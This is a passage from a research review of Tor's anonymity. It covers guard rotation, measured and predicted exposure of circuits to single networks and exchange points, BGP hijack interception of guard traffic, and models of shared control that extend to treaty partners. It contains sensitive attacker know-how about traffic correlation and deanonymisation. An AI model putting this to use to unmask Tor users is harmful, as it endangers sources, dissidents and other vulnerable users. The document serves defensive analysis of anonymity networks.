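The network results depend on inferred routes, whose accuracy researchers have since tested against measurements. The route calculation ignored the 12% of links for which the map lacked commercial relationships. Where two ASes met at several exchanges, the analysis counted all of them, which may overstate how much traffic is visible at exchanges. Results from five networks in two countries are also weak evidence about a user in Brazil or Iran, and "best" and "worst" refer only to those five networks.

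The relay results don't depend on the map, but they do depend on guard settings that Tor has since abandoned.

### Fewer guards, kept for longer

Keeping guards for longer concentrates exposed circuits on fewer people without reducing the average number. Dingledine and colleagues explain that this may be a good trade if a person's habits are stable, because the first hostile guard learns most of what there is to learn, and switching to an honest one afterwards doesn't restore the lost privacy. If habits change or the information goes stale, a user with a hostile guard gains something by switching. They left open how to weigh these two cases. Anyone who periodically redraws a panel of keyholders faces a similar choice, since each redraw is another chance to pick a bad keyholder.

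Earlier simulations had supported slower rotation. *Changing of the Guards*, by Elahi, Bauer and colleagues, simulated adding one corrupt guard to the network after all clients had made their first choice. When clients replaced guards only if they became unavailable, 10% had used the corrupt one after eight months. Under the rotation rules of the time, 14% had used it within three months.

The 2014 proposal was for each client to use one guard instead of three and keep it for nine months. An attacker with a share g of guard capacity would then have a probability of about g of being a client's guard at any given time, instead of roughly 3g. So that clients wouldn't be stuck with a slow guard, the proposal would also raise the minimum bandwidth for guards from 250 KB/s to 2 MB/s. This would remove about 7% of guard capacity and raise the attacker's share to 1.07g, a small increase compared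 with the reduction from 3g to g.

Using one guard instead of three also makes users harder to recognise. A set of three could almost identify a user, because among a million users, fewer than two on average would have even the most likely set. With one guard, the median user would share it with about 2,000 others.

Only 40% to 50% of the guards a client might have chosen in the first half of 2013 were still available six or nine months later. Hayes and Danezis (2015) showed in *Guard Sets for Onion Routing* that a single long-term guard would be the best choice if the network never changed and relays never failed, but that with realistic failures it could still leave users identifiable by their guards.

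Tor adopted the single guard in 2014 but not the nine-month lifetime. *The move to two guard nodes* (Perry, 2018) reports that clients were changing guards about every three and a half months by 2018. Perry wanted clients to use two guards, mainly because the family and subnet rules already forced them onto a second one occasionally, which observers could notice. Perry acknowledged that an attacker would catch users about twice as fast with two guards. An attacker with 10% of capacity would have a 50% chance of catching a user after four rotations, or about 14 months.

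The directory authorities made the change in June 2022, mainly to cope with overloaded relays. In *We're trying out guard-n-primary-guards-to-use=2*, Roger Dingledine told relay operators that it moved Tor to a different point in the trade-off between performance and safety. Nine days later, he reported that performance seemed to have improved. Tor's specification still suggests one primary guard, but the Tor Project's *Consensus Health* (2026) page for 16 November lists two as the live setting. The guard lifetime is still 120 days.

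The guard formula gives a rough idea of what these changes did for users. The following figures assume an attacker with 10% of guard capacity, and guards that never go offline:

| Guard settings | Guards drawn in six months | Chance that at least one is hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Three guards, each kept 30 to 60 days (2013) | About 14 | 77% |
| One guard, kept nine months (2014 proposal) | 1 | 10% |
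| One guard, kept three and a half months (2018) | 2 | 19% |
| Two guards, each kept three and a half months (since 2022) | 4 | 34% |

The real risk under the current settings is somewhat higher than 34%, because guards go offline and some expire early. Clients keep a list of reserve guards, and the 120 days run from when a guard joins that list. Under the rules in the Tor Project's *The algorithm*, a reserve guard that a client starts using late can expire as little as seven weeks after its first use. But 10% of guard capacity is probably harder to get now. Tor had about 3,000 relays in 2013 and more than 9,400 in November 2026, so 100 MiB/s would almost certainly be a smaller share of the total.

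The same arithmetic does not apply to the results for network attackers. In the worst location, one AS caught between 46% and 76% of users on the first day, before any client had replaced a guard on schedule. Using two guards instead of three would lower those figures somewhat, but keeping guards longer would not change them.

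## Measurements of the networks that carry Tor traffic

The Tor Project keeps a complete record of past relays, which Johnson and colleagues could replay in their simulations, but no comparable record exists of the networks that carried each connection. Researchers can predict those networks from the tables that routers use to forward traffic, or they can send test packets and see which networks the packets cross. They can make predictions for any two addresses, but the predictions can be wrong. Test packets follow real routes, but researchers rarely control a machine in the right place to send them.

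Most of these studies count a circuit as exposed if a single AS can see both ends of it, whether or not the AS's operator tries to match the traffic.

### Different addresses, same network

In 2004, Feamster and Dingledine looked up the AS of each of Tor's relays, then about 35, for *Location Diversity in Anonymity Networks*. Three were in the network of Speakeasy, a US internet provider, but had addresses in different /16 blocks. The subnet rule would therefore let a client put any two of them in one circuit, even though Speakeasy could watch both. Mixmaster, an older network for anonymous email, had the same problem. Five pairs of its servers shared an AS, and in three of those pairs the two addresses differed even in their first number. Feamster and Dingledine warned that choosing relays by address block could give users a false sense of security.

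Five years later, Edman and Syverson, in *AS-awareness in Tor Path Selection*, checked how often this affected circuits. By September 2008 Tor had 1,238 relays in 474 ASes, and about 70% of the relays shared an AS with a relay in a different /16. But only 113 of 15,000 circuits simulated under Tor's rules, or 1 in 133, had a guard and an exit in the same AS. Far more circuits were exposed to the networks that carry traffic to and from the relays.

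### Predicting routes from routing tables

A BGP routing table lists, for each block of addresses, the chain of ASes that a packet would cross to reach it. Some networks share their tables with researchers through collection projects such as Route Views at the University of Oregon. Feamster and Dingledine used tables from 53 ASes when the internet had about 17,000.

They had to infer the other routes. The chains show which ASes connect to each other and give clues about who pays whom. An AS normally won't carry traffic between two of its own suppliers, because it would have to pay both of them for that traffic. The method rules out such routes and picks the shortest of those that remain.

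Feamster and Dingledine applied this method to customers of US home internet providers visiting US websites, using 10,000 random guard-exit pairs. A single AS could see both ends between 10% and 30% of the time, depending on the provider and the site. The AS that did so most often was always a large backbone carrier. Some combinations of provider and site were much worse. AOL customers who read CNN, for example, were exposed whichever relays they used, because AOL's parent company also owned CNN's network.

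Exposure also depended on the direction of traffic. For traffic from the provider Comcast to the news site Indymedia, 45% of guard and exit pairs were exposed, compared with 9% for traffic going the other way.

### Why distance does not ensure independence

Feamster and Dingledine argued that adding relays in faraway places such as Asia would probably make circuits less independent, because of how those relays connect to the rest of the internet. Different users can reach a well-connected network through different neighbours, but a remote network may depend on one or two large carriers, which then see nearly all the traffic to and from its relays. If the same carriers also serve websites, a circuit that uses a distant relay as its guard is more likely to have one carrier at both ends.

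This can happen with nearby relays too. Relays at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology sent and received most of their traffic through one carrier, Level 3, which was on 29% of the predicted routes between Tor relays in different ASes. Feamster and Dingledine suggested placing relays in the ASes with the most neighbours, although these tended to be the backbone carriers.

Their argument about distance was a deduction, because neither Tor nor Mixmaster had a relay in Asia at the time. The Malaysian routes that Wang and Cho studied two decades later support it, because hosts from three countries depended on the same few carriers there. But a distant relay with several unrelated carriers could still make circuits more independent, so distance isn't harmful in itself.

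### Whether growth and country rules helped

Edman and Syverson first repeated the 2004 analysis with a better method, which estimated unknown routes from known ones. With the same users, sites and relays, they found that a single AS could observe 39.4% of circuits in at least one direction, so the original estimates had been too low.

Edman and Syverson then compared the Tor network of 2004, which had 33 relays, with that of September 2008, which had more than 1,200. Over that time, the share of the network held by an attacker with one average relay would have fallen almost 40-fold. But the average chance that a single AS could see both ends of a connection fell only from 38% to 22%, and it rose for 6 of the 48 combinations of provider and website they compared. New relays often joined ASes that already had relays, and the more remote ones still depended on the same carriers. Edman and Syverson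 expected further growth to help even less.

They also collected better data on who used Tor by running two relays for a week and counting connections by the AS at the other end. Fewer than 2% of the ASes they saw accounted for more than half of the connections, both from users and to destinations. Deutsche Telekom's network was the source of nearly 11% of user connections. ChinaNet was the second-largest source and the largest destination. Anyone on ChinaNet who visits a site on ChinaNet is exposed whichever relays they use, because ChinaNet carries both ends of the connection.

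With this more realistic mix of users and sites, Edman and Syverson tested rules that would force the relays in a circuit apart:

| Rule for choosing relays | Circuits exposed to a single AS |
|---|---|
| Uniformly at random | 20.5% |
| Tor's rules in 2008 | 17.8% |
| Tor's rules, with every relay in a different country | 17.6% |
| Tor's rules, with every relay in a different AS | 16.7% |

With 15,000 simulated circuits for each rule, chance alone could explain the difference between Tor's ordinary rules and the country rule. Requiring relays to be in different ASes helped slightly more. Neither rule could do much, because both concern where the relays are, and most of the exposure comes from the networks in between.

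Edman and Syverson still saw some value in requiring a circuit's relays to be in different countries, because one government would then find it harder to pressure all of their operators. Spreading keyholders across countries would have the same benefit and limit.

### Exchange points

In 2007, Murdoch and Zieliński asked volunteers who ran relays in the UK to trace the routes from their machines to the sites and home providers in the 2004 study. According to Edman and Syverson, large exchanges such as LINX in England, DE-CIX in Germany and AMS-IX in the Netherlands appeared on 32% of the paths. To analyse their own performance, some exchanges already record a small sample of the packets they carry. Murdoch and Zieliński showed that such samples could be enough to match the two ends of a Tor connection.

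The 32% is a share of individual paths. An exchange has to be on the path at both ends of a circuit, which happens less often. Relays outside the UK may also use exchanges less than UK relays do.

### What a state could see

In 2016, Nithyanand, Starov and colleagues published the widest-ranging of these estimates in *Measuring and Mitigating AS-level Adversaries Against Tor*, as part of their work on Astoria, a Tor client that tries to avoid such observers. They ran an ordinary Tor client through one VPN server in each of ten countries: Brazil, China, England, France, Germany, Iran, Italy, Russia, Spain and the United States. In each country the client loaded 200 websites, half of them the most popular locally and half sensitive sites that a government might block. The researchers recorded the circuits and then predicted which networks carried the traffic on each side of the circuit, in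 both directions.

Up to 40% of circuits were exposed to a single AS. Treating ASes with the same owner as one attacker raised this only to 42%, although the increase was larger in Brazil and Germany, where large telecoms groups own many ASes. For state-level attackers, the figure was 85%.

Nithyanand and colleagues assumed that a state could see all the traffic of every AS operating on its territory. They counted a circuit as exposed if at least one such AS was on the guard side and one was on the exit side, even if the two had different owners. They considered only the state the user was in.

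Under this definition, the guard side is almost always exposed. A user in France reaches every guard through an internet provider operating in France, so the French state can see that half of the circuit. The 85% is therefore close to the share of circuits whose exit side included any network operating in the user's country. Exit sides often include such a network when people visit local websites. Of the 200 sites for the United States, 95% made requests to networks inside the country, as did 57% of those for Russia and 47% of those for China. The share of exposed circuits could be much lower for users who mostly visit foreign sites.

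The method also looks at networks rather than cables. If a carrier operates in the user's country, it counts whenever it is on a route, even if the packets never came near that country. The 85% figure therefore depends on the assumption that a government could legally make the carrier hand over traffic from its equipment abroad. But the figure leaves out foreign states, and states that share what they collect.

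Both the 40% and the 85% may also be too high because Nithyanand and colleagues considered several possible routes instead of predicting one. They kept every route that was as short as possible and fitted the usual commercial preferences, and counted a circuit as exposed if any combination of these routes had a network in common. To test the effect of this, they examined 20,000 circuits that their method had flagged as exposed to a single AS. Every plausible combination of routes was exposed in a quarter of these circuits, while fewer than half of the combinations were exposed in 44% of them.

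Another limitation is that the measurements used only one VPN server in each country, and users of other networks there may have quite different routes. The researchers therefore also simulated users in 100 randomly chosen ASes per country. In China and Iran, 8% of the combinations of user and website had fewer than 10% of their guard and exit pairs safe, while 18% had no exposed pairs.

In the same simulations, more than 15% of combinations of user and website had no safe option when the client had only one guard, while two guards did about as well as three. Nithyanand and colleagues concluded that a single guard protects well against hostile relays but makes clients more vulnerable to hostile networks. This is true for clients that look for safe circuits, but for clients that ignore networks when choosing circuits, a single guard should mainly concentrate the exposure on fewer users.

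### Predicted routes compared with measured ones

All of this depends on how well researchers can predict routes. Juen, Johnson and colleagues tested this in *Defending Tor from Network Adversaries* (2015) using traceroute, which sends packets set to expire after one step, two steps and so on. The router where each packet expires usually replies, and the replies together reveal the route. Volunteers ran traceroute on 28 relays, which had about a quarter of Tor's guard and exit capacity. They collected 17.2 million traces to addresses across the internet, and 5.3 million of these gave a complete chain of ASes.

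The most likely predicted route had a different set of ASes from the measured route 80% of the time. Even with five guesses per route, the method got the right set less than half the time.

Juen and colleagues then simulated a typical Tor user for a week and compared measured and predicted routes on the connections for which they had both. The measured routes exposed 10.9% of connections to a single AS, and the most likely predicted routes exposed about 11%. But only 2.6% of connections were exposed under both methods, compared with about 1.2% expected if the methods were unrelated. Prediction therefore estimated the total risk well, but it was poor at identifying which connections were at risk, or from which AS. The simulated user was also almost certain to have at least one exposed connection during the week.

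Including more predicted routes made the estated total less accurate. With the five most likely routes for each path, the method flagged almost half of all connections as exposed, yet missed about four in ten of those that measurements showed to be exposed. Nithyanand and colleagues used a different algorithm but also counted every plausible route, so their 40% figure is probably well above what measurements would have shown.

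The predictions for exchange points were much too high. The predicted share of connections with the same exchange at both ends was 35% to 40%, but the share in the traces was less than 1%. Like the earlier simulations, the predictions counted every exchange where two networks met, although a packet crossing between two networks passes through at most one. Most of the traces crossed no exchange.

This weakens some of the results that Johnson and colleagues got from simulations two years earlier. Juen and colleagues, who included Johnson, concluded that the earlier work had probably overstated the risk from a single exchange about tenfold. The error for ASes varied widely. The carrier Hurricane Electric was predicted to be among the most dangerous but never appeared at both ends in the traces, while another carrier, TeliaNet, appeared about as often as predicted. The comparison between single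 exchanges and companies that own several used the same method that inflated the earlier estimates, so its percentages are also doubtful. A company that owns several exchanges could still combine what it observes at each of them.

The measurements have their own weaknesses. The researchers had both predicted and measured routes for only 0.8% of the simulated connections. They could trace routes only outwards from the relays, so they missed any AS that appeared only on routes towards them. Some routers never reply to traceroute, and the researchers filled some gaps with pieces of other traces.

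### Both directions, and changes over time

In *RAPTOR*, Sun, Edmundson and colleagues (2015) measured the missing direction. They used RIPE Atlas, a worldwide network of probes from which researchers can run traceroutes, and chose 70 probes in ASes with many Tor users, guards, exits or popular destinations. They traced the routes between these probes in both directions every day for three weeks, covering 62,500 possible circuits.

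On the first day, 12.8% of circuits were exposed to an AS that saw traffic flowing the same way at both ends. This is close to the 10.9% that Juen and colleagues measured. When Sun and colleagues also counted ASes that saw only the returning traffic at one end or both, the figure rose to 21.3%.

Tor's encryption doesn't hide the acknowledgements in returning traffic, which contain running totals of the data received. Sun and colleagues tested whether these could link clients to servers by having 50 clients download 100-megabyte files through Tor from 50 servers. Using only the acknowledgements at both ends, they matched 96% of the clients to the right server after five minutes and made no false matches. With only 50 candidates and such large files, this was much easier than finding one user among many.

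The exposure also grew over time, because links failed or networks changed their routing. By the end of the three weeks, 31.8% of the circuits had been exposed at some point. In a month of BGP records, the number of exposed circuits also rose for 60% of the combinations of user and destination, and by half or more for a fifth of combinations. The networks between a user and a guard can therefore change even when the user keeps the same guard for months.

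Gegenhuber and colleagues point out that the three-week figure was probably too high for real users, because Tor clients don't choose all those circuits equally often. The main estimates for a single AS differ in their users, sites and years, so they are only roughly comparable:

| Study | How the researchers found routes | Directions counted | Exposed circuits or connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feamster and Dingledine | Predicted, one route per path | One | 10% to 30% |
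| Edman and Syverson | Predicted, one route per path | Both | 18% |
| Nithyanand and colleagues | Predicted, all plausible routes | Both | Up to 40% |
| Juen and colleagues | Measured | One | 11% |
| Sun and colleagues | Measured on one day | One | 13% |
| Sun and colleagues | Measured on one day | Both | 21% |
| Sun and colleagues | Measured over three weeks | Both | 32% |

Using measured routes instead of predicted ones greatly lowers the estimates for exchange points. For single ASes, measured routes give about the same total as the most likely predicted route, and a much lower total than counting every plausible route. Counting both directions and allowing for changes over time raises the estimate again.

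### Hijacked routes

An attacker who isn't on a route can sometimes get onto it by sending false BGP announcements, which networks often accept from their neighbours. Routers prefer the most specific announcement, so if a guard's provider announces a block of 512 addresses and an attacker announces the half that contains the guard, traffic for the guard goes to the attacker.

In a simple hijack, the attacker doesn't forward the traffic, so connections break, but the attacker still learns the addresses of everyone trying to reach the guard. In an interception, the attacker forwards the traffic to its destination, so the connections survive and the attacker can match them with traffic at the other end.

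Sun and colleagues intercepted traffic to their own guard relay, with one US research site acting as the honest network and another as the attacker. About 35 seconds after the false announcement, traffic from all 50 test clients had moved to the attacking site. No connections broke, and the researchers matched 90% of the clients to the right server. At the time, more than 90% of the address blocks containing Tor relays were large enough to hijack this way.

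Sun and colleagues also found that known hijacks had already affected Tor relays. In April 2014, Indosat, an Indonesian telecoms company that usually announced about 300 blocks of addresses, suddenly announced more than 417,000. These included the addresses of 44 Tor relays, 38 of them guards. The same year, a thief who was hijacking networks to steal Bitcoin diverted traffic for a guard in Montreal. They did not claim that anyone meant to attack Tor, but neither the Tor community nor researchers had noticed that relays were affected. A survey of routes can therefore establish that two relays were independent on the day of the survey, but an attacker can change the routes in under a minute.

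### Hosting companies and the Russian case

In 2022, Gegenhuber and colleagues used RIPE Atlas to repeat measurements that Mayer had led in 2020. They traced routes from popular internet providers in Germany and the United States, as in 2020, and added Russia. They estimated the chance that each autonomous system (AS) would appear at each end of a Tor circuit, but did not give an overall rate of exposure.

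The highest risks sometimes came from hosting companies. In one example, the user was at the researchers' own institute in Austria and the destination was a copy of the Tor Project's website hosted by the German company Hetzner. As the site's host, Hetzner was certain to see the exit side. There was a 22.4% chance that it also hosted the user's guard and could therefore see both ends. Over IPv6, which fewer guards support, the chance was 35%. Tor's rules can't prevent this because they only compare relays with each other, not with the destination.

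The results changed little between 2020 and 2022, although Tor's relays were in 11% fewer ASes by 2022. The main gap in the data was for exits. Networks with RIPE Atlas probes accounted for only 43% of the chance of being selected as an exit, compared with 80% for guards. The researchers could trace routes to the remaining exits but not from them.

For Russia, Gegenhuber and colleagues chose websites hosted in Russia or Ukraine that the Russian government had blocked. Individual ASes were less likely to see both ends of a Russian user's connection than of a German or American user's. Nearly all the well-placed ASes belonged to Western companies. The exception was the Russian network Rascom, which was both one user's provider and a carrier for one of the sites. The researchers inferred that a regional attacker, such as a state, could not match the traffic of local Tor users.

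This result doesn't contradict the 85% figure, because the two studies measured different adversaries. Gegenhuber and colleagues considered each AS separately, whereas Nithyanand and colleagues let a state combine the traffic visible to all the networks on its territory. If a Russian user visits a site hosted in Russia, the user's provider is at one end of the connection and the site's host is at the other. Neither company can observe both ends alone, but a government that could compel both companies could. Gegenhuber and colleagues acknowledge that states could force ASes to cooperate, and that their probes covered networks with only 26% of Russia's internet users. Their result is therefore weak evidence about what the Russian state could do, although it is good evidence that no single Russian carrier dominates these routes.

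### How much of Tor depends on one carrier

Wang and Cho measured dependence on individual carriers with a score called AS hegemony. They used routing tables shared by a set of networks, called observation points. For each observation point, they calculated the fraction of its routes to Tor's guards that passed through a given AS, giving more weight to guards with more bandwidth. They then discarded the highest and lowest results and averaged the rest, because an AS next to an observation point would otherwise look more important than it is. A score of 0 means that an AS carries none of the weighted routes, and 1 means that it carries all of them. They did the same for exits, with one snapshot a year from 2015 to 2024 and one a month in 2025.

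The leading AS on the guard side has become less dominant. Level 3 scored 0.15 in 2015 and Telia peaked at about 0.13 between 2020 and 2022, but no AS has scored above 0.08 since 2023. Wang and Cho attribute these shifts mostly to mergers and reorganisations among the carriers, which relay operators can't influence.

On the exit side, a single relay operator had a large effect. The Dutch charity Hart voor Internetvrijheid put its more than 300 exit relays in one AS that connects to the internet through SURF. This raised SURF's score from almost nothing to 0.59, and the score of GTT, a carrier from which SURF buys transit, rose to 0.15. The charity was adding exit capacity, Tor's scarcest resource, but putting it all in one place let SURF see a large part of Tor's exit traffic. Declaring the relays as a family would not change what SURF could see.

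Changes in relay capacity at individual hosts can also alter routes in distant countries. In December 2025, the share of routes between Singapore and Tor's exits that passed through the local carrier Viewqwest rose from about a third to a half. The share passing through NewMedia Express, another Singaporean carrier, fell from a third to zero. Wang and Cho trace both changes to a loss of relay capacity at a Malaysian host and a gain at a Spanish one, where the number of relays had grown from four to five.

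SURF's score of 0.59 is not its share of Tor's exit traffic. According to Wang and Cho's own data, the charity never had more than about 20% of exit bandwidth. Their formula also gives more weight to ASes with more internet addresses, which probably explains much of the difference. A host with 20% of the bandwidth and six times the other hosts' average number of addresses would score 0.6. The score is more useful for showing that dependence on SURF rose sharply than for measuring how much traffic SURF carried.

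A carrier's share of exit traffic is not the rate at which it can identify users, because it needs to see both ends of a circuit to do that. SURF was not among the five leading ASes on the guard side. Even if it had matched the highest score there, it would have been at both ends of less than 5% of circuits, assuming the two sides were independent.

The risk is higher for SURF's own users. SURF provides internet access to Dutch universities, so it sees the guard side of every circuit a student there builds. The exposed share of that student's circuits is the share that leave through exits behind SURF. For a user in Brazil whose route to her guard avoids SURF, the exposed share is zero until the route or the guard changes.

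## Models of shared control, from corporate ownership to treaty partners

A Tor user who worries about hostile networks rarely knows which ones are hostile. She may suspect that a government can force local companies to help it, that two carriers have the same owner, or that a hosting company is careless. *20,000 In League Under the Sea* (2015), by Jaggard, Johnson and colleagues, describes a way to turn such suspicions into the probability that one attacker sees both ends of her circuit.

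Earlier models assumed that an attacker who compromised one relay was no more likely to compromise another. Johnson, Syverson and colleagues (2011), in *Trust-based Anonymous Communication*, let users trust some relays more than others but made the same assumption. Under it, two relays in the same rack are as safe a pair as two on different continents, if all four are equally trustworthy individually.

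### A graph of who controls what

The newer model is a graph in which an arrow from A to B means that an attacker who controls A may thereby gain control of B. The bottom of the graph contains what an attacker wants to watch, namely relays and the routes between a client and a guard or between an exit and a destination. The middle contains things that give access to those targets, such as ASes, exchange points, relay families, hosting services and the corporations that own them. Legal jurisdictions are near the top. A typical chain runs from a government to a corporation on its territory, to a hosting service the corporation owns, and to a relay on one of that service's machines. The graph has no cycles, so a computer can work through it from top to bottom.

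Jaggard and colleagues designed their system to fill in much of this automatically. It takes relays and families from Tor's directory, infers routes from BGP records, groups ASes and exchange points by owner using lists from earlier studies, and assigns relays to countries by IP address. But it has no reliable source showing which company hosts a relay or which corporation owns that company, so users have to add those links. Without them, the graph includes common ownership of hosting companies only where that ownership also appears as common ownership of ASes.

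Users then estimate how likely the attacker is to control each item. For people who don't think in percentages, Jaggard and colleagues suggested five levels, from "surely trustworthy" (2%) to "surely compromised" (99.9%). Even at the best rating, the risk adds up over a long route. If ten unrelated items each have a 2% risk, the attacker has an 18% chance of controlling at least one.

### How risk passes down the graph

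The program turns the graph into a Bayesian network, in which the risk to each item depends only on the items with arrows leading to it, called its parents, and on its own weaknesses. Once it is clear which parents the attacker controls, the probability that the attacker also controls the item is:

1 − ∏(1 − p) × ∏(1 − q)

For each parent the attacker controls, p is the chance that this control extends to the item. Each of the item's own risks, such as outdated software, has its own q. Each factor is the chance that one way in fails. Multiplying the factors gives the chance that they all fail, and subtracting the result from 1 gives the chance that at least one succeeds.

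Suppose Alice's guard and exit are at the same hosting company. There is a 10% chance that an attacker controls the company, and therefore both relays. If it doesn't, it still has a 5% chance of controlling each relay, independently of the other. The overall risk for each relay is therefore 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05, or 14.5%, and the chance that the attacker controls both is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05², or 10.2%. If the two relays had the same 14.5% risk but nothing in common, the chance of losing both would be only 2.1%.

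Control of a company doesn't always give an attacker every machine. Suppose instead that it gives the attacker any particular relay only half the time. The risk to each relay falls to 9.75%, but the risk of losing both depends on what "half the time" means:

| If the attacker controls the host | Risk to each relay | Risk of losing both |
|---|---|---|
| It gets both relays or neither, with equal probability | 9.75% | 5.2% |
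| It has a separate 50% chance at each relay | 9.75% | 3.0% |
| It can afford to tap only one of the two | 9.75% | 0.7% |
| No shared host, same individual risk | 9.75% | 1.0% |

Each relay's risk is the same in every row, but the risk of losing both relays varies sevenfold. Rating relays one at a time therefore can't show how likely an attacker is to get both, and the same is true of keyholders.

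The model is exact for the first two rows but not the third. Jaggard and colleagues found that strict limits on an attacker's resources would make the network too slow to compute, so they enforced them only on average. A user who says the attacker can tap just one of two relays therefore gets the 3.0% answer, which is about four times too high. The model also assumes that separate attackers act independently, although a government and an internet provider it controls might tap the same equipment.

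### An attacker called The Man

Most users have no particular enemy in mind, so Jaggard and colleagues proposed a general-purpose attacker called The Man as a possible default. The Man has a 10% chance of controlling each organisation that runs ASes or exchange points. His chance of controlling a relay family ranges from 0.1% to 10% and is lower for families whose relays have been online more. They reason that keeping a relay running for a long time costs money and that experienced operators are harder to hack.

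The researchers applied this to the Tor network of 1 December 2013, using a map of 46,368 ASes. They simulated users in 58 networks that accounted for about 95% of the client traffic in an earlier measurement. The simulated users connected to a chat server popular with Tor's developers, and their clients followed Tor's normal rules, including the family and subnet rules.

The Man could still see both ends of 13.2% of circuits on average, ranging from 10.8% in the safest of the 58 networks to 16.4% in the least safe.

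A rough calculation shows where the 13.2% comes from. The median route on the map crossed four ASes. If The Man has a 10% chance of controlling each of four separate organisations, he has a 34% chance of controlling at least one. With four different organisations at each end, he sees both ends about 12% of the time (34% of 34%). If the two routes share one organisation, the figure rises to about 17%. Most of the 13.2% therefore comes from the number of organisations on each route, which the family rule does not change.

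The result also depends heavily on the assumed 10% risk per organisation, for which there was no direct evidence. With a 5% risk, the same rough calculation gives 3.4% instead of 12%. The Man is more useful for comparing circuits or networks than for estimating how often anyone watches both ends of a circuit. Jaggard and colleagues used it this way to test clients that choose safer paths, an approach that *Avoiding The Man on the Wire* (2015) developed further.

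The model of The Man also omits governments, which are at the top of the graph. His chances of compromising different organisations are independent, so the model excludes cases where one government gives him several at once.

### Adding governments and their treaties

A mutual legal assistance treaty (MLAT) commits two countries to help each other with criminal investigations, for example by collecting evidence. A state that can't force a foreign network to hand over records may be able to ask that network's own government to do so.

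Jaggard and colleagues put treaties in the graph by giving each country two entries, one for the power it starts with and one for the power it ends up with. A treaty passes power from one country's starting entry to the other's final entry, where it stops. An attacker that starts with Australia can therefore use Australia's partners but not the partners' partners. A country might persuade a partner to use another treaty on its behalf, but Jaggard and colleagues left this out because such power is weaker and harder to define. They counted 559 treaties, all of which were between two countries, in force, and about criminal matters other than extradition.

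The researchers tested the effect of these treaties on invented states, to avoid arguments about what real governments can do. A program assembled each state from real countries, favouring those where high-capacity submarine cables come ashore. The researchers chose several sets of limits on a state's size, and the program drew one state at random for each set.

The routes came from real traceroutes that 57 relays had run to random addresses across the internet, most likely the same volunteer measurements that Juen and colleagues used. The researchers located the routers by their internet addresses, then paired routes from different relays to stand for the two ends of a circuit. A state could see one end of a circuit if the route for that end passed through its territory.

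| Invented state | Countries, including treaty partners | Saw both ends alone | Saw both ends with full cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, Guatemala, Japan, Singapore and Spain | 53 | 1.9% | 73.7% |
| Ecuador, Fiji, Guam and Qatar | 9 | Under 0.1% | 10.3% |
| Fourteen small states and territories, including Albania, Honduras and Tanzania | 22 | Under 0.1% | 0.6% |

Under full cooperation, partners help the state in two ways. A partner that can see both ends of a circuit may pass on the link it has made, which alone raised the five-country state's share from 1.9% to 66%. The state may also watch one end while a partner watches the other, which alone raised the share to only 24.8%. Most of the gain therefore came from at least one partner that could already link users without help. Even full cooperation left out circuits where two different partners each saw one end, so a group that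 pooled everything would have seen more.

Jaggard and colleagues then gave each partner only a 50% chance of cooperating and repeated the calculation 10,000 times. In the median trial, the five-country state saw both ends of 31.7% of paths. In a tenth of trials it saw no more than 12.7%, and in another tenth at least 72%.

That median is a poor guide to the typical outcome. Any given set of partners exposes at least as many paths when they also combine their views as when they only pass on links they made alone, yet the reported median was higher without combining, at 59.6%. The most likely explanation is that most of the state's reach depended on a single partner, probably the United States. The trials would then fall into two clusters, with and without that partner, and the median could land in either almost by chance. The four-country state's medians jump similarly, from 0.2% to 10%. If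 this explanation is right, the five-country state would see well over half of all paths when its strongest partner cooperates and perhaps a third or less when it doesn't.

### Why counting countries measures little

The nine countries in the second row of the table could expose 17 times as many paths as the 22 in the third. The fourteen-country state's weak result is unsurprising because the researchers had capped its cable capacity. But judged only by number of countries, it would have ranked as the most dangerous of the three before treaties were added.

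Cable capacity isn't a good measure either. Cables with about 40% of total capacity came ashore in the five-country state, but it saw both ends of only 1.9% of paths by itself. Treaties also change the ranking of countries. Switzerland has no coast, but cables with at least three-quarters of the world's capacity came ashore in the countries it had treaties with. Colombia, Brazil and Japan ranked in the top five by their own cables but outside the top 15 when treaty partners' cables were included.

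The definition of a country can also hide common control. The fourteen-country state included the US territories of Guam and American Samoa, the British territory of Montserrat, and French Guiana, which is part of France. The experiment treated all four as separate countries because its treaty data did, and the United States, the United Kingdom and France were not among the members or their partners. If the United States can act through Guam, or Guam through the United States, 0.6% is far too low.

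Edman and Syverson found that forcing relays into different countries barely reduced exposure to single networks. The number of countries on a keyholder panel matters less than whether one government, with the help it can realistically get, can reach k of the keyholders.

The percentages are rough, and Jaggard and colleagues called their analysis preliminary. They treated all 57 relays as both guards and exits, all equally likely to be chosen, whereas real clients favour fast relays. The destinations were random addresses, so the results don't reflect where Tor's users live or which sites they visit. They also assumed that traffic returns by the same route, which probably made the figures too low, judging by Sun and colleagues' measurements in both directions. Their assumption that a state can watch every router on its territory probably made the figures too high. The contrast between 1.9%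 and 73.7% is more reliable than either number, because both came from the same paths.

### The idea of a treaty cartel

Sarah Cortes, one of Jaggard's co-authors, built the treaty database used in the experiment. *MLAT Jiu-Jitsu and Tor* (Cortes, 2015) explains how such cooperation might work in law.

In Cortes's hypothetical example, a corrupt police agency in Australia wants to find a New York journalist's source, who is in Australia. The journalist's messages travel through relays in China, Finland and Malaysia, all of which have treaties with Australia. Internet providers in those countries have already installed equipment that automatically intercepts traffic on request. The agency follows the messages from relay to relay by matching their timing, until it reaches the source. Cortes calls this an MLAT cartel attack. In a variant called the "buddy" attack, the circuit passes through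 Iran, which doesn't work with the Australian police. Iran records the traffic anyway and supplies the missing data later.

The agency would need less help than this. It only has to match the two ends, and the source's end is already in Australia, so it needs just one partner that can see the journalist's connection to the guard. The United States could do that, and so could China, where the guard is.

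As legal evidence, Cortes cites treaties that had come to cover surveillance as well as documents and witnesses. In 2005, a US official told the Senate that a new treaty with Germany was the first American one to list telecommunications surveillance as a form of available help. A European Union convention from 2000 allows joint investigation teams, whose members can ask their own authorities for surveillance as if the case were domestic. The Budapest Convention on cybercrime lets a country pass on information without being asked. Some treaties had also dropped the rule that the conduct must be a crime in both countries.

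These provisions make a cartel legally possible, but they aren't evidence that one has ever linked a Tor user to a destination. Cortes also proposed using the number of treaties a country has as one sign of its hostility to online privacy. By that measure the Cook Islands, with about 150 treaty relationships, would look threatening, although few Tor circuits can pass through a remote group of Pacific islands.

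### How dependable treaty partners are

Treaty partners can refuse requests. The US treaty with Germany allows surveillance only in accordance with each country's own law. The US treaty with the UK excludes political offences and requests contrary to important public policy. In 1989 John Kerry, then a senator, assured colleagues that each of the treaties before them had an "escape clause" for cases of suspected abuse.

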